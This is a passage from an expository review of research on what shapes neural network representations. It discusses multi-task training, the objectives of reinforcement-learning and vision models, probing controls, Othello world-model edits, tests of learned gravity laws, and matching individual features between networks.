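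This is the best controlled evidence so far for Huh and colleagues' proposal that solving more tasks makes representations converge. It also goes further than their argument requires, because the single-task networks already distinguished the cities, and training on more tasks made the arrangement of those cities converge. When Park trained a network on all seven tasks, its directions of greatest variation formed a world map that was recognisable without a probe. Nobody yet knows why training on several tasks makes the map so prominent.

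Adding tasks also increased the number of distinct training examples. Each task came with a million distinct lines of text, so a two-task network was trained on twice as many distinct lines as a single-task one, although the total number of lines was the same. All seven tasks depend on the same two coordinates for each city. Writing poetry and proving theorems have much less in common, so training on both may not lead to such close agreement. Park tested only small networks with one basic architecture.

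### New cities that stayed off the map

The seven-task network appeared to use a single map for every task. Park tested this by inventing 100 cities, placing them in the Atlantic and fine-tuning the network on questions about them. If the tasks share a map, a network that learns where the new cities are from one task should also be able to do the other tasks with those cities.

The fine-tuning data contained 100,000 lines about the new cities, all from one task. Park mixed in 20,000 lines from the original training data so that the network wouldn't forget the old cities. Park also added a few hundred lines from each task, without new cities, so that the network would keep answering all seven kinds of question.

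When the network learned about the new cities from angles, it also improved substantially on the other tasks, but when it learned about them from distances, it could use them only for distances. Fine-tuning the seven-task network on one task was more likely to help with another if networks trained separately on those two tasks had similar representations. This is surprising, because the seven-task network had learned all the tasks together.

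Park then fine-tuned on all 21 pairs of tasks, expecting each pair to work at least as well as the better of its two tasks alone. Pairs that included distance often did worse. Park also fitted a linear probe to the representations of 4,000 of the original cities and used it to locate the new ones. The errors were nearly ten times larger when the fine-tuning included distance.

When Park included the invented cities from the start of training, the probe located them as accurately as any others, so their position in the middle of an ocean was not the problem. Distance also interfered with learning in a network with about four times as many parameters, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

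A representation can therefore appear unified, both by eye and when probed, without behaving as one when training continues. Park hypothesizes that fine-tuning on distances stores the new cities in directions that the other tasks don't use. The evidence for this is correlational, and Park doesn't claim that making the distance task's representation more similar to the others would solve the problem. But after fine-tuning on distances, the network could answer distance questions about cities that a probe fitted to the old map could not locate, so a probe's failure on newly learned material doesn't mean that the network hasn't learned it.

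### Two ways of learning a maze

Park's experiment used tasks with different answers, whereas Halvagal and colleagues kept the problem the same and changed what the network learned to output. Their maze copies one that neuroscientists built for mice, in which reaching the goal takes six successive choices between two paths. The network's input is a view of the maze from above. They trained one network with DQN, which estimates the value of each action, and another with PPO, which mainly learns which action to take. The two networks had the same architecture apart from their output layers, and both learned to solve the maze.

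Halvagal and colleagues grouped locations in the maze in two ways. They first grouped locations that are equivalent under the maze's symmetry, like the two cells beside the goal in the 2×2 grid, and then grouped locations that have the same best action. For each kind of group, they measured the cosine similarity between the network's activations, which is 1 when two activation vectors point in the same direction. After training, DQN represented symmetric locations similarly but showed little similarity between locations with the same best action, while PPO showed the opposite pattern.

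The two groupings overlap too little to make this contrast misleading. Of all pairs of locations, only 2.4% were symmetric, while 30% had the same best action. Of the symmetric pairs, 62% also had the same best action, so DQN was bound to show some similarity between locations with the same best action. But only 5% of the pairs with the same best action were symmetric, so symmetry cannot account for PPO's grouping.

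DQN and PPO also differ in the data they learn from. DQN uses stored experience, some of it from earlier in training, while PPO uses only its recent behaviour. To separate the effect of the data from that of the objective, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third network with SARSA, which estimates action values like DQN but learns from its current behaviour like PPO. They compared all three algorithms in a smaller maze with four levels of choices. SARSA grouped locations by symmetry, as DQN did, which suggests that the grouping comes from the objective rather than from how the data were collected.

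It is less certain that DQN and SARSA represent symmetry as such. Halvagal and colleagues point out that in this maze, grouping locations by value gives the same result as grouping them by symmetry. A network that represented only each location's distance from the goal might produce much the same pattern. The objective would still explain that pattern, since distance from the goal determines value, but the network wouldn't need to have learned any symmetry.

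Including a quantity in the objective doesn't guarantee that it will shape the representation. The PPO network, for example, estimated state value from the same layers that it used to choose actions, yet its value estimates were less accurate than DQN's and its representation was organised around actions. Halvagal and colleagues conclude that the training signal for actions dominated the signal for value.

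### From mazes to games and language models

Halvagal and colleagues found a weaker version of the contrast in two games. In Cartpole, the agent keeps a pole upright by pushing a cart left or right, and in Pong, it moves a paddle up and down. Neither game has a convenient exact list of equivalent states, so the researchers used mirror images instead, reflecting Cartpole from left to right and Pong from top to bottom.

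In Cartpole, DQN and PPO both represented states similarly when the network chose the same action in them, but only DQN did so for states that were mirror images of each other. In Pong, DQN represented mirror images slightly more similarly than random pairs of states, while PPO grouped states by action only in its later layers. Mirror images are only some of the equivalent states in these games, so a weak result could mean that the network represents symmetry weakly or that the test missed other symmetries.

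Halvagal and colleagues then asked whether the difference affects what a network can learn next. They trained networks on one of three Atari games (Breakout, Space Invaders or Pong) for 10 million steps, replaced the output layers, and continued training on another game. In five of the six combinations, DQN finished with a higher score than a network trained only on the second game (though one gain was just 0.01 points), while PPO did so in only one.

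DQN's failure fits the proposed explanation. Training on Space Invaders first reduced its score on Pong, whose symmetry runs in a different direction, from 11.78 to 5.89. DQN's largest gain came from training on Space Invaders before Breakout, where the direction is the same. However, the results come from only three seeds, and many of the gains were small compared with the variation between runs. DQN and PPO also differ in other ways that could affect transfer. Halvagal and colleagues suggest a stronger test, which is to train PPO to represent symmetry and see whether it then transfers better.

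They also described a smaller maze to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a language model, in six different formats. In every format, the model had similar representations for locations that shared the same best action. When the prompt drew the maze as a tree, symmetric locations also had more similar representations than other locations at the same depth. This effect was weaker when the prompt listed the maze's connections in order, and it disappeared when the connections were in random order.

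The model's weights were the same throughout, so its training objective cannot explain the change. The maze was also the same, and only its description varied. Researchers who compare two language models using prompts in different formats could therefore mistake an effect of the format for an effect of training.

### Training with and without labels

In vision, the change of objective can be larger. A *supervised* network learns to predict labels that people have given to images, and a *self-supervised* network, such as DINOv2, learns from the images alone. The theory in the earlier sections suggests that labels should push a network towards representing mainly what separates the labelled classes, while self-supervision should preserve more of the variation between images.

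Ghosh, Chorghay and colleagues (2025), in *Why All Roads Don't Lead to Rome*, tested this by changing the objective partway through training. They first trained a network on images from 100 classes with Barlow Twins, a self-supervised objective that matches altered versions of an image while keeping the network's features uncorrelated. They then measured the variance of the activations along a series of perpendicular directions, ordered from greatest to least. The variance closely followed a power law, in which the nth direction has a variance proportional to 1/n^α. If α is 1, the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first. Such a representation captures broad differences between images and still has some variance left for many finer ones.

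Fine-tuning the network to classify the same images made it more accurate, but its activations no longer followed a power law well. Ghosh and colleagues argue that a classifier needs only the hidden factors that determine the class, so variance should be high in those directions and drop sharply after them. Fine-tuning on a different set of images had the same effect, although that changed the data as well as the objective. They also found the power law in most of the human visual cortex areas they examined, but not in some higher areas. They suggest that those areas are more specialised, but this can't be tested by changing a brain area's objective.

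A representation can spread its variance over many directions and still miss important details. In *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, Chung and Kim (2026) tested whether 26 pretrained networks encoded how the parts of an image fit together. Each network had to match a picture of simple shapes to one with the same shapes in the same positions but different colours. The incorrect options had the same shapes in the wrong positions.

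Barlow Twins scored 44.6%, while one version of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, scored 13.8%. Yet both scored 91% on a common measure of overall geometry, the share of variance outside the single strongest direction. Across all 26 networks, this measure barely correlated with the ability to match the shapes.

Chung and Kim explain the gap by looking at how a network f responds to a small change δ in an image x:

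f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J(x)δ.

The *Jacobian* J(x) is a matrix that describes how strongly each activation responds to each pixel. If changes to the image have covariance Σ, the resulting changes in the activations have covariance of about J(x)ΣJ(x)ᵀ. Barlow Twins penalises correlations between features, which acts directly on this covariance and encourages the network to respond to many kinds of change independently. A classification loss mainly controls the responses that help separate the classes.

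To test this explanation, Chung and Kim estimated how many independent kinds of change each network responds to. From the Jacobian's singular values σᵢ, which measure the strength of its response in different directions, they computed

(Σσᵢ)² / Σσᵢ².

This measure equals 10 if the network responds equally in ten directions, and 1 if it responds in only one. Its correlation with the matching scores was 0.69. However, the networks differed in architecture as well as objective. The three highest scores all came from networks with the ResNet-50 architecture, which none of the others had. Even among those three, scores ranged from 34.0% to 44.6%, so architecture alone doesn't explain the results.

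### Whether similarity carries over to other images

The objective can also affect how far a similarity score generalises. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024) compares 64 vision networks on 23 collections of images, ranging from flowers and cars to satellite photographs and medical scans. It computes CKA for every pair of networks on each collection, then checks whether the pairs that are most similar on one collection are also the most similar on another.

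The average correlation between collections was 0.756, so a score from one collection is a useful but imperfect guide to the score from another. Self-supervised networks had the most consistent pattern of similarities. The least consistent comparisons were between supervised networks and networks trained to match images with text. Architecture and size affected consistency less than the objective did.

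The networks trained on images and text were the most similar to each other. The self-supervised networks were less alike, but their similarities were more consistent from one image collection to the next. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that learning explicit categories from labels or captions ties features to those categories, so the features generalise less well to images that don't contain those categories.

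These were existing networks, so their objectives and training data did not vary independently. For example, only networks trained on images and text used the largest datasets, and every network trained on a collection with about 21,000 object categories was supervised. To reduce the influence of architecture and size, Ciernik and colleagues chose a convolutional network and a large transformer for each of the three kinds of objective, and compared each of these six networks with all the others. The six networks' similarities to self-supervised networks were again the most consistent.

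This check doesn't remove the effect of the training data. In a separate comparison, Ciernik and colleagues used four architectures trained by supervised classification of either objects or scenes. The similarities between the scene networks were more consistent than those between the object networks, which shows that training data can matter even when the kind of objective is the same. The choice of layers may also have contributed to the main result. Ciernik and colleagues point out that the layers they used from self-supervised networks may be further from the training task than those from the other networks.

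The results also bear on whether networks become more alike as they improve. On datasets limited to one kind of subject, such as flowers or pets, networks with similar accuracy usually had similar representations. On ImageNet, with its 1,000 varied classes, many pairs of accurate networks had quite different representations. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that varied images with informative backgrounds give networks several ways to classify them correctly. The similarity between accurate networks may therefore depend on how many ways there are to classify the test images well.

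### General early layers and specific late layers

Almost any image network learns edge detectors in its first layer, whether or not it is trained with labels, whereas the last layer of a classifier has one output for each class. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) measured where features change from general to specific.

"How transferable are features in deep neural networks?" (Yosinski et al., 2014) randomly split ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. It then copied the first few layers of one network, froze them, and trained new layers on top to classify the other half. If the combined network did as well as one trained entirely on that half, the copied features were general enough for both tasks.

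Copying layers can also reduce accuracy by separating neighbouring layers that have adapted to each other. To control for this, Yosinski and colleagues froze the first few layers of a network and trained new upper layers on the same classes as before. Accuracy still dropped when they split the network in the middle, because training the upper layers alone could not recover the adaptation. Without this control, they would have mistaken the drop for evidence that the middle layers were specific to their task.

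The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. In layers 3 to 5, most of the drop in accuracy came from separating layers that had adapted to each other. In layers 6 and 7, it came mainly from features that were too specific to the original classes. Features also transferred less well when Yosinski and colleagues put man-made objects in one half and natural ones in the other. All of these tasks involved classifying objects in photographs, so the experiment shows that early features are general across fairly similar tasks. Each half also had its own images, so the data changed along with the task.

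A later experiment kept both the images and the labels the same. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained ResNet-50 networks to classify ImageNet with nine different training losses, the formulas that score a network's errors. The networks therefore had the same task but slightly different objectives. The researchers then measured how similar the networks' layers were, using two random seeds for each loss. Most layers were highly similar across losses. Consistent differences between losses, beyond those between seeds, appeared only in the last third of the network.

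Those late differences strongly affected how well the features transferred to a new task. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged only from 77.0% to 77.9%. But when Kornblith and colleagues froze the features just before the output and trained a linear classifier on them to recognise models of car, accuracy was 60.3% with the standard loss and 36.7% and 15.3% with two alternatives. The alternative losses had grouped the images of each class more tightly, discarding differences within a class that the new task needed. Fine-tuning all the layers instead brought every network to about 91%.

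This pattern doesn't apply to every network. In Park's single-task networks, layer 3 was less similar across tasks than layers 4 to 6. Images contain edges that the first layer of a vision network can detect, but Park's city codes contain no geographical information, so the network has to identify the city before it can represent its location. The most general features may therefore appear wherever the network first represents something that many tasks can use, which is not always in the earliest layer.

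### Which changes matter most

These experiments use different measures, so any ranking of their effects is approximate. Representations changed most when switching between narrow objectives that reward different outputs, such as distances instead of angles, or the value of an action instead of the choice of one. Adding labels to a self-supervised network also changed its representation substantially, by concentrating the variance on what the labels distinguish. Changing only the formula for scoring errors had the smallest effect, mostly in the layers nearest the output.

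The breadth of training seems to matter as much as the kind of change. Replacing a network's only task could greatly alter Park's maps, but replacing both tasks of a two-task network changed them little more than a new seed did. A modest change in the objective of a broadly trained model is therefore more likely to affect late layers and particular features than to reorganise the whole representation. With the invented cities, however, fine-tuning on one narrow task was enough to put new information outside the shared map, so this inference shouldn't be relied on too heavily.

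## Testing whether a network uses what can be read from it

A successful probe shows that a network's activations contain the variable the probe was trained to find, but not that the network uses it. Researchers have several stronger tests. Control tasks check whether the probe has learned to compute the variable by itself. Interventions change the decoded variable in the activations and check whether the network's output changes to match. Fine-tuning shows whether the network relies on the variable when it learns something new.

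### What a probe's accuracy is worth

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had, using representations from ELMo, an early language model. For the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as a past-tense verb. Because the tags are random, a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which tag. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

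A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was barely better on the real tags, and it could have memorised nearly all of them. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real tags by a tenth of a point.

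Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify each word, which helps a probe memorise.

For the same reason, low selectivity isn't always caused by the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a prompt-based probe that got 74.48% of random tags right. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't contain anything relevant to random labels. A representation that identifies each word contains what a probe needs to look up that word's label.

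Another possibility is that the variable is obvious from the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each probe with a *floor*, which is how well simple features of the input predict the variable, and a *ceiling*, which is how well the full input predicts it. The share of the gap that the probe recovers is

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

An earlier group of researchers used probes to read users' age, gender, education and social status from a chat model's activations, with an accuracy of 0.94 to 0.98. Garg found that a classifier using only short sequences from the conversations' text reached 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations came from role-played users and made these attributes obvious, so the probes' accuracy is not evidence of whether the model represents its users. Probes for whether a statement is true beat the text-based classifier by much more. After training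 on comparisons between numbers, they reached 0.97 on Spanish–English translations, where the text-based classifier was at chance.

The ceiling matters when comparing probe scores across datasets. Garg trained transformers to combine the results of several studies, then probed them for a quantity they needed to weight the studies correctly. On a different kind of data, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the new data contained less information about the quantity. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe recovered 82% of the gap, up from 78%, so the lower R² did not mean that the representation had deteriorated.

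These baselines make a probe's result more credible, but they don't test whether the network uses what the probe found.

### Editing the board in an Othello network

Othello is a two-player game on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour, so a player needs to know the colours on the board to tell which moves are legal. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal play. Its only input was the list of squares played so far, without the rules or the state of the board.

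The network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate was still 0.02% when Li and colleagues left out every training game that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

They then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% they got wrong on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with 26.2% at the same layer of the untrained network. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a nonlinear probe might itself have computed the board.

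*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) largely removed this doubt. It showed that a linear probe can decode the board if it classifies discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move. Earlier linear probes had performed poorly because they classified discs as black or white. The relative coding suits the task because the same rule for legal moves then works for both players.

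Garg's baselines support this reading. A classifier that was given the player who placed each disc, but did not account for colour changes, reached an accuracy of 0.80 for black and white. The linear black-and-white probe scored 0.74, so it gave no evidence that the network tracked colour changes. For "mine" and "yours", the baseline was 0.81 and the linear probe scored 0.99.

To find out whether the network used the board, Li and colleagues edited it. Suppose a square holds a white disc. They adjusted the activations x in small steps until the probe reported a black one:

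x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where L is the probe's error when the edited board counts as correct, and α is the step size. They made the edit in the fourth layer and again in every later one, because the later layers also draw on activations from earlier moves, which still reflect the original board.

The network's predictions changed to fit the edited board. Li and colleagues counted the moves it wrongly included or left out. Over 1,000 positions, it averaged 0.12 errors after the edit, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. On another 1,000 boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have encountered these boards in training, so it must have worked out the legal moves from the edited activations. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) likewise summarises the later research as showing that the network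 first updates its board, then uses it to predict legal moves.

Li and colleagues also edited squares one at a time to measure which ones influence a prediction. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were mostly those that made the predicted move legal. In a second network, trained on games between expert players, many other squares mattered too, as expected if it had learned some strategy. Both networks predict the next move in the same game, but the best prediction depends on who is playing. The second network had far fewer games to learn from and made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time, so weaker training may account for some of the difference.

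### Learning something new about the same boards

A network could use the board when predicting moves but not when learning anything else. Vafa and colleagues, who also trained the networks for the walker on a line, tested for this with an *inductive bias probe*. They fine-tuned the network on a small new task and looked at how it generalised. Unlike an ordinary probe, this method doesn't read a variable from the activations.

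For Othello, they gave each board a random label of 0 or 1. They fine-tuned the network on 100 openings with their labels, recorded its predictions for other openings, and repeated this with 100 sets of labels. The same moves in a different order can lead to the same board. If the network relies on the board, it should always make the same prediction for openings that lead to the same board, and often make different predictions for openings that lead to different boards.

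Let m(x) be the fine-tuned network's prediction for opening x, and let φ(x) be the resulting board. The two scores are

R-IB = P( m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′) ),

D-IB = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ).

R-IB measures whether the network makes the same predictions for inputs that share a state, and D-IB measures whether it makes different predictions for inputs with different states. A network that always predicts 1 would have a perfect R-IB and the worst possible D-IB. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. Their baselines are networks trained on the small task from random weights, without first learning to predict moves.

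| Architecture | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, trained on moves | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, trained on moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

After training, all five architectures predicted legal moves more than 99% of the time. But learning to predict moves lowered D-IB in all five, meaning they became more likely to treat different boards alike. R-IB rose in the four architectures that carry a state from one move to the next, meaning they became more consistent about openings that lead to the same board. The transformer's R-IB did not change.

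Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards by their legal next moves. This is the coarser partition that a single prediction requires, like the three classes for the walker. To test this, they computed D-IB separately for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and for pairs with different legal moves. For the transformer, it was 0.458 for the first group and 0.625 for the second, and it was also lower for the first group in the other four architectures. They also fine-tuned a Mamba network to output the whole board. When it got the board wrong, the board it produced often had exactly the same legal moves as the true one.

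This is good evidence that the objective affects how the networks generalise, but Vafa and colleagues don't report the same split for untrained networks, and boards with the same legal moves may also resemble each other in other ways. Predicting random labels is also an unusual task, because two boards that differ by a single disc get unrelated labels. A network that represented the board perfectly but assumed that similar boards have similar labels would therefore score lower on D-IB.

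The paper's transfer results are more favourable to training. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the networks to say which colour had more discs, whether black had more discs in the top or bottom half, and whether black had more discs along the edges. Networks that had learned to predict moves beat untrained ones on all three tasks in every architecture, so they must have learned something useful about the board. On the first task, learning to predict moves first raised the transformer's accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6%.

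How well the two scores predict this kind of success is less clear. Vafa and colleagues combine them into the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB) and report that networks with better scores transfer better, but they give the correlations without signs. Of the five trained networks, the RNN has the highest ratio and the lowest accuracy on all three tasks. In four of the five architectures, the untrained network has a higher ratio than the trained one, even though it transfers worse.

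### Orbits without a law of gravity

In their best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that learns to predict planetary orbits also learns Isaac Newton's law of gravity. Johannes Kepler could predict orbits by describing them as ellipses. Newton later explained them with his law, which also applies to many other problems.

A transformer with 109 million parameters was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next coordinates at each step. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999.

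Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to output the gravitational force on each planet. In Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its star and r is the distance between them. The network predicted the forces in our solar system poorly after training on 1% of the true values. They next fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of solar systems. To find the law its predictions implied, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different laws, none close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law in all five samples.

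Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network learned separate rules of thumb instead of one law. Alternatively, the network may have learned something closer to the law, but fine-tuning destroyed what it had learned.

### Whether fine-tuning destroys what it is meant to measure

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue for the second explanation. They repeated the orbit experiment, but fitted a linear probe to the original network without changing its weights. On 50 sets of solar systems unlike those in training, the probe's predictions of the force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network. A linear probe on the raw coordinates reached 0.45, so a good part of the first probe's accuracy came from the network's own computation.

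They also compared the network before and after fine-tuning. The early layers stayed almost the same, but in the deeper layers, CKA between the two versions fell below 0.2. The neurons that changed most became less correlated with a planet's speed and its distance from the star, but their correlation with mass did not fall.

Internò and colleagues blame the fine-tuning data. Every example had a star of the same mass, whereas the original training data covered a wide range, so the network could fit the examples without retaining what it had learned about other systems. This plausibly explains the poor force predictions in our own solar system. It doesn't explain the five conflicting laws as easily, because Vafa and colleagues drew the solar systems for that experiment from the same wide range of star masses as the original training data.

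Testing a network after fine-tuning can also overstate what it had learned beforehand. In a simulation of supernovae, Internò and colleagues' networks failed at their own prediction task, and the best linear probe's estimates of energy had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the true values. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, evidently because the network learned about energy from the new examples.

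The case for a hidden law of gravity is still weaker than a correlation of 0.91 suggests. The probe's predictions were off by about 25% on average. The formula that Internò and colleagues found to fit those predictions isn't Newton's law either, because it adds an unexplained term to the 1/r² term. Most importantly, they showed that the force can be decoded, but not that the network uses it to predict orbits, since nobody edited the decoded force and checked whether the predicted orbit changed, as Li and colleagues did with the Othello board.

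Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found a more basic problem in the original network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network had to learn that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. A straight line through the token vectors matched the true coordinates with an R² of 0.86. The network had learned roughly where each bin was, but neighbouring positions were jumbled, so distances computed from the learned positions would be unreliable.

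Liu and colleagues then trained small transformers on continuous coordinates and varied only how many past positions each one was given. With two positions, a linear probe recovered the force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999) and the shape of the ellipse less well (about 0.9). With 100 positions, R² was about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse. Two positions are enough to calculate the next one from the force, whereas a network given a long stretch of the orbit can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. Fitting an ellipse also gave more accurate predictions, because it is less sensitive to noise.

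The world and the objective were the same for all these networks, so the difference came from the architecture. Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force are both true of the planets. A network that fails a test for Newton's law may have learned another true description of the same orbits, which the test would miss because the researchers were looking only for Newton's. Liu and colleagues' evidence also shows only that information can be decoded from a network, not that the network uses it.

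Vafa and colleagues define a foundation model as a learning algorithm, which takes a dataset and returns a prediction function, and their test describes how that algorithm generalises. The result depends on the original representation, how the weights change and the new data. This is the right thing to measure for someone who plans to fine-tune a model, but the orbit and supernova results show that it isn't a reliable measure of what the original network represents.

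For Othello, some evidence suggests that heavy fine-tuning isn't the main problem. Vafa and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning steps from 10 to 500, and the transformer's D-IB stayed between 0.585 and 0.629. If fine-tuning were gradually erasing the board, D-IB should have been clearly higher after 10 steps than after 500. The amount of data mattered much more. Going from 10 examples to 500 raised the transformer's D-IB from 0.363 to 0.853 but lowered its R-IB from 0.862 to 0.578. With more examples, the transformer distinguished more boards but became less consistent across openings that lead to the same board, which a network relying on the board should not do.

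These results are compatible with Li and colleagues' edits. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes a common working definition in which a network has a world model if its internal representation is enough to reconstruct the hidden state of the process behind the data. The Othello network meets that standard and also uses its board representation to choose legal moves. This doesn't mean that fine-tuning will build on that representation, just as fine-tuning on distances didn't put Park's invented cities on the shared map.

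### Agreement before and after a decision

Two networks can also contain the same information and use it differently. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang looked for this in 16 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions.

They divided each model at the first layer where a probe could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it, and the drop was larger than 0.4 for 89 of the 91 pairs in the main comparison. They conclude that models agree on how to encode a problem but not on how to produce an answer. CKA was also higher on the problems that most models got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830), although the reverse was true in mathematics.

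Usama and Chang then asked whether the models share information about correctness, and whether they use it. They trained a probe to predict from one model's activations whether that model would answer correctly. When they applied the probe to another model, it was right 66% of the time. They then removed from a model's activations the directions that the probe relied on, and counted how many answers changed. On the problems that all 14 models in the main comparison had solved, 1.5% of answers changed, but there were only five such problems. On the 224 problems that at least ten models had solved, 5.5% changed.

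The 66% accuracy is only about three points better than always guessing the more common outcome, which would have been right 62.9% of the time. Removing the information may have had little effect because the probe that predicts correctness was picking up how hard a problem is, and a model doesn't need to represent a problem's difficulty to solve it. So the result doesn't show that models ignore the other information they share, such as the content of the question.

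The drop in CKA, from an average of 0.875 before the decision to 0.274 after it, also doesn't establish how sharply shared encoding is split from separate computation. Networks with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for trained networks, so the score before the decision is hardly higher than architecture alone can produce. Usama and Chang didn't calibrate their scores, and with only 800 problems, chance may have inflated them. Their paper also reports an average CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in a separate analysis, without explaining how this fits with the 0.274. A split is still plausible, and it fits the finding that objectives mainly affect late layers in image networks.

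### Identical outputs from a fractured network

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) further examines the gap between behaviour and internal structure by comparing small networks that each produce a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so running it on every pixel draws the whole picture. Drawing each hidden neuron's activations in the same way lets us see how the network builds up its picture.

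Picbreeder was an experiment in which networks evolved through an open-ended search instead of training towards a fixed target. One of its networks draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues used ordinary gradient descent to train another network to draw the same skull. The two pictures matched, but the hidden neurons looked completely different. The evolved network had a fairly orderly structure, while the trained one had what the paper calls a *fractured entangled representation*.

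A representation is fractured if a network handles one concept with several disconnected pieces, such as adding numbers one way for physics problems and another way for calculus. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, as when changing the hair colour in a generated image also changes the leaves in the background. Kumar and colleagues gradually changed the weights of image-generating networks to see how the pictures varied. The networks with more orderly representations were much better at varying one concept at a time.

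Braun and colleagues had already shown that networks can compute the same function with very different representations. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that training towards a single fixed objective tends to produce disorderly representations, and that this could make large models worse at generalising and at learning new things. They present this as a position to debate, and their evidence comes from what they call a toy domain. The objective also wasn't the only difference between their evolved and trained networks, because the evolved networks grew their architecture during the search, whereas the trained ones had a fixed architecture. Language models train on a vast range of text, which might lead them to reuse one mechanism in many contexts, as training on several tasks did for Park's maps.

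If the hypothesis is right, even interventions have to be tested under a wider range of conditions. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes fracture as two representations being equivalent on all observed data but responding differently to interventions. An edit might also succeed in one context and fail in another where the network uses a separate copy of the concept. Li and colleagues' 2,000 edited boards are strong evidence partly because half of them could never occur in a game. Few experiments on language models have tested a decoded concept this far outside the conditions in which researchers found it.

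## Matching individual features between networks

Li and colleagues' edits showed that one Othello network uses its internal representation of the board. A researcher can expect the same kind of edit to work on a second network only if they know that it has the same feature. A high similarity score between the networks' whole representation spaces doesn't guarantee that it does.

Suppose one unit in a network is active for medical text and another for French text, and the two signals are independent and vary equally. In a second network, one unit responds to the sum of the two signals and another to their difference. The second network's activations are a rotation of the first's, so CKA is 1. But the second network has no unit for medical text alone, and the highest correlation between units across the two networks is only 0.71.

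### How matching works

To match features, researchers run both networks on the same inputs and record how active each unit is. They then compute the correlation between every unit u in the first network and every unit v in the second:

r(u, v) = (1/N) Σ (u_t − μ_u)(v_t − μ_v) / (σ_u σ_v),

where t runs over N inputs, and μ and σ are each unit's mean and standard deviation. The simplest rule pairs each unit with its most correlated counterpart, but several units may then have the same partner. A stricter rule keeps a pair only if each unit is the other's best match. Researchers can also use the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

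As with whole-space scores, researchers compare the result with results from shuffled inputs and untrained networks. As another control, they randomly rotate one network's layer, which preserves its information but replaces the original units with mixtures of them. If the rotated layer matches just as well, the individual units have no special significance.

### Neurons that recur

Early evidence that similar neurons recur across networks came from vision. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) compared an image generator with other vision networks on 1,600 generated images. It kept pairs of neurons in which each was among the other's five nearest neighbours. Sometimes several neurons matched for one concept, such as a face, so the paper grouped those that also resembled each other within the generator.

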